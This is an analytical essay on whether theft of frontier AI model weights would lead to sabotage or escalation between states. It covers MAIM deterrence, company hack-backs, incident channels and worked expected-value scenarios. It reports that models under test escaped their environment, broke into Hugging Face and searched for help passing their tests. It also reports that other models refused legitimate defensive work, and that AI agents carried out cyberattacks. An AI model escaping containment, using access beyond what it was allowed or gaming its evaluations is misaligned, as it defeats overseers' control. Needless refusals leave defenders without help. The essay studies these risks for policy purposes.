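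The cyber evidence poses another problem for MAIM, because its supporters can't count on both the mildness of cyber operations and the fear of a devastating response. Stuxnet sabotaged a strategic programme without provoking force, which suggests that a state might tolerate mild sabotage of an AI project. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, and cyber sabotage that does only brief damage, while fairly safe, doesn't stop a project. If a state uses bombs to stop it for longer, the record of restraint after hacking no longer applies.

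Theft makes this kind of enforcement harder. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, it assumes that outsiders can detect a certain level of AI progress and stop it, and that stopping it prevents smarter-than-human systems. A state that steals a finished model skips the long training run that outsiders might have noticed, and bombing the laboratory that trained the model wouldn't remove the stolen copy.

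Governments' need to observe each other's AI progress also creates a version of Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma. A government can count buildings from space, but it may have to break into a laboratory to learn how capable an unreleased model is. The intruder might only want reassurance that its rival isn't about to win, but the victim sees someone close to its weights. If MAIM encouraged more of these intrusions, victims would discover more of them without knowing their purpose, which could set off a crisis.

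### When the victim is a company

Almost all the evidence on retaliation is about governments. The datasets record what states did, and participants in the surveys and wargames mostly say what a state should do. But the owner of a frontier model is usually a company, which could discover a theft and respond before its government knows about it.

Lohn writes that only states can claim to use offensive cyber operations legitimately, yet companies do much of the work of stopping attacks. US law doesn't let a company break into someone else's computer to recover or delete stolen data. Companies have sometimes tested this limit. In January 2010, the New York Times reported that Google engineers tracing a theft from the company's networks had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source.

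An AI company would have a strong motive to go further, and perhaps the means, since its own models may be very good at hacking. It would also weigh the risks differently from a government, because other people would bear most of the harm from an international crisis. Suppose an attempt to delete the stolen copy has a 20 percent chance of success, success would save the company $10 billion, and the company expects the attempt to cost it $500 million in legal and other expenses. Trying would gain the company $1.5 billion on average, and a small chance of an international crisis would hardly change that figure.

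China would probably suspect the US government of involvement in the attack, and might assume that it had ordered the attack or knowingly allowed it. American agencies similarly link Chinese companies' conduct to Beijing. China might not believe a US official who truthfully denied responsibility. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset would leave out the company's attack because no government had approved it. If the Chinese government retaliated against an American agency, the dataset would record the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

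Companies might also be more cautious than governments. A firm could lose foreign customers, face prosecution, or frighten investors by revealing how badly it had protected its main asset. Nobody has measured which motives would have more influence. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recommends that future exercises vary private-sector cooperation and the risk of escalation. A game about stolen weights could do this by having one player control the company and another the government.

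As a simple precaution, governments could agree with AI companies in advance on who may do what after a theft. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies and research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Such guidelines could require a company to preserve the evidence after a theft, call the government and let it handle any operation abroad.

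### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. According to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a closed environment. The models found a flaw in the environment, escaped, and searched for information that would help them pass the tests.

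Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It first tried to investigate with American models, but they refused to handle the attack code because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defence from attack. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an openly available model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese firms that US agencies later accused of distillation.

According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people there didn't at first know where the attack had come from. The two companies then cooperated, and the incident did not escalate. This is only mildly reassuring, because both companies were American and OpenAI admitted what had happened. If the same models had broken into a Chinese laboratory and copied weights, OpenAI would have had to convince a suspicious government that no human had ordered it.

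The intrusion doesn't fit neatly into RAND's 2008 categories. It was accidental in that nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the models took several deliberate-looking steps toward a goal. Investigators who saw careful planning would have good reason to suspect an intelligence agency. In the *Denying the Obvious* experiments, a denial reduced the pressure to escalate even when people had little reason to believe it, so a true but implausible denial might still help.

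*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. The responses they favoured depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and a response suited to one could be wrong for another. For example, a threat may deter a government but not an agent that nobody controls, and cooperating with Beijing makes sense against a rogue agent but not if Beijing was responsible.

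One explanation for why past cyber operations have rarely led to escalation is that attackers avoid the most provocative targets. That explanation could also apply less when AI agents carry out the attacks. In July 2026, according to Lee, a tool running up to eight AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems for four days. It compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli firm that studied the attack couldn't tell which AI model the tool had used. Lee doesn't say whether a person chose the later targets.

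If agents choose targets for convenience, they may attack some that a cautious official would have ruled out. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible operations, an attacker who avoided the dangerous ones ran a 0.1 percent risk of provoking force each time. An agent that picked at random would run a risk of about 2 percent. Real agents wouldn't pick at random, and their operators could forbid certain targets, but those restrictions might fail, as the OpenAI models' confinement to a test environment did.

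Nonzero describes a worse case. Someone uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, commentators blame China on thin evidence, and a president orders an attack on China's grid in return. Each step resembles something that has happened on a smaller scale, including the false suspicion of Iraq in 1998. The president's decision is the most doubtful step, given how often governments have waited or blamed someone else.

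A direct channel between governments could help in both cases. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. For a runaway agent, the channel would work only if the company told its government quickly and the government passed on enough technical evidence to be believed. The channel would help less after a real theft, because the thief would have every reason to use it to lie.

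### One theft, worked through twice

Suppose hackers working for Red copy the weights of an unreleased model from a laboratory in Blue. The laboratory notices three weeks later. Nobody is hurt, every system still works, and Blue's intelligence services are fairly sure Red did it. They have also found the data centre where Red seems to be running the model. Blue's leaders have to decide whether to sabotage the data centre.

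They might compare the expected gain from sabotage with the expected harm. Let V be the value to Blue of stopping Red from using the model, p the chance that sabotage stops Red, C the harm from a serious conflict, and r the chance that sabotage starts one. Sabotage looks worthwhile if p × V is greater than r × C. In both versions below, p is 50 percent, r is 10 percent and C is 100, and only V changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

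| | Lead of about six months | Lead thought decisive |
|---|---|---|
| What Blue believes it has lost | Half a year's advantage | Its protection against future defeat |
| Value of stopping Red (V) | 1 | 50 |
| Expected gain from sabotage (p × V) | 0.5 | 25 |
| Expected cost (r × C) | 10 | 10 |
| Does sabotage look worthwhile? | No | Yes |

In the six-month version, Red would soon have had a similar model anyway, and Blue will soon have a better one. The forecast is that Blue fixes the security flaw, publicly blames Red for the theft, and perhaps restricts chip sales. The evidence on trade-secret theft and distillation supports this forecast fairly well. Blue might delay even the trade restrictions to protect a summit.

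In the decisive version, the theft looks the same to Blue's investigators, but Blue's leaders believe the model can speed up AI research so much that whoever uses it best will be militarily unbeatable. Sabotage therefore looks worth the risk to them. If a cyber attack would stop the data centre for only a week, they may favour something more violent for the same reason. No past theft shows what a government would do in this situation.

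The closest evidence comes from another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Over six runs, players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Some who worried more about AI safety preferred an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up a clear lead.

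That fits the two versions, but it isn't experimental evidence. Players brought their own beliefs about AGI, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage may have been more hawkish to begin with. Researchers could fix this by randomly telling some teams that experts put the lead at six months and others that experts consider it decisive, keeping everything else about the theft the same.

Red can make sabotage less worthwhile for Blue by spreading its copies across many sites. If that cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, Blue's expected gain in the decisive version falls from 25 to 5, below the expected loss of 10. This supports Mazarr's preference for dispersal and resilience over threats. But Blue may see the copies spreading and decide to act before the chance of success drops below 20 percent, the point at which sabotage stops being worthwhile. Overconfidence would add to the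 risk of an attack, since a leader who thinks the chance of success is 50 percent when it is really 10 will order sabotage that isn't worthwhile even by that leader's own standards.

Red and Blue may also see the theft differently. Red's intelligence agency might think it has saved its companies half a year of work, while Blue's leaders think they are about to lose the next war. If Blue then attacks the data centre, Red will see a wildly excessive response to ordinary spying. Red's theft would then be a case of inadvertent escalation. In a paper in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps, co-author of the 2019 survey experiment, sees miscalculation in the uncertain period before AGI as the main danger. In that period, neither government could prove to the other which view of the theft was right.
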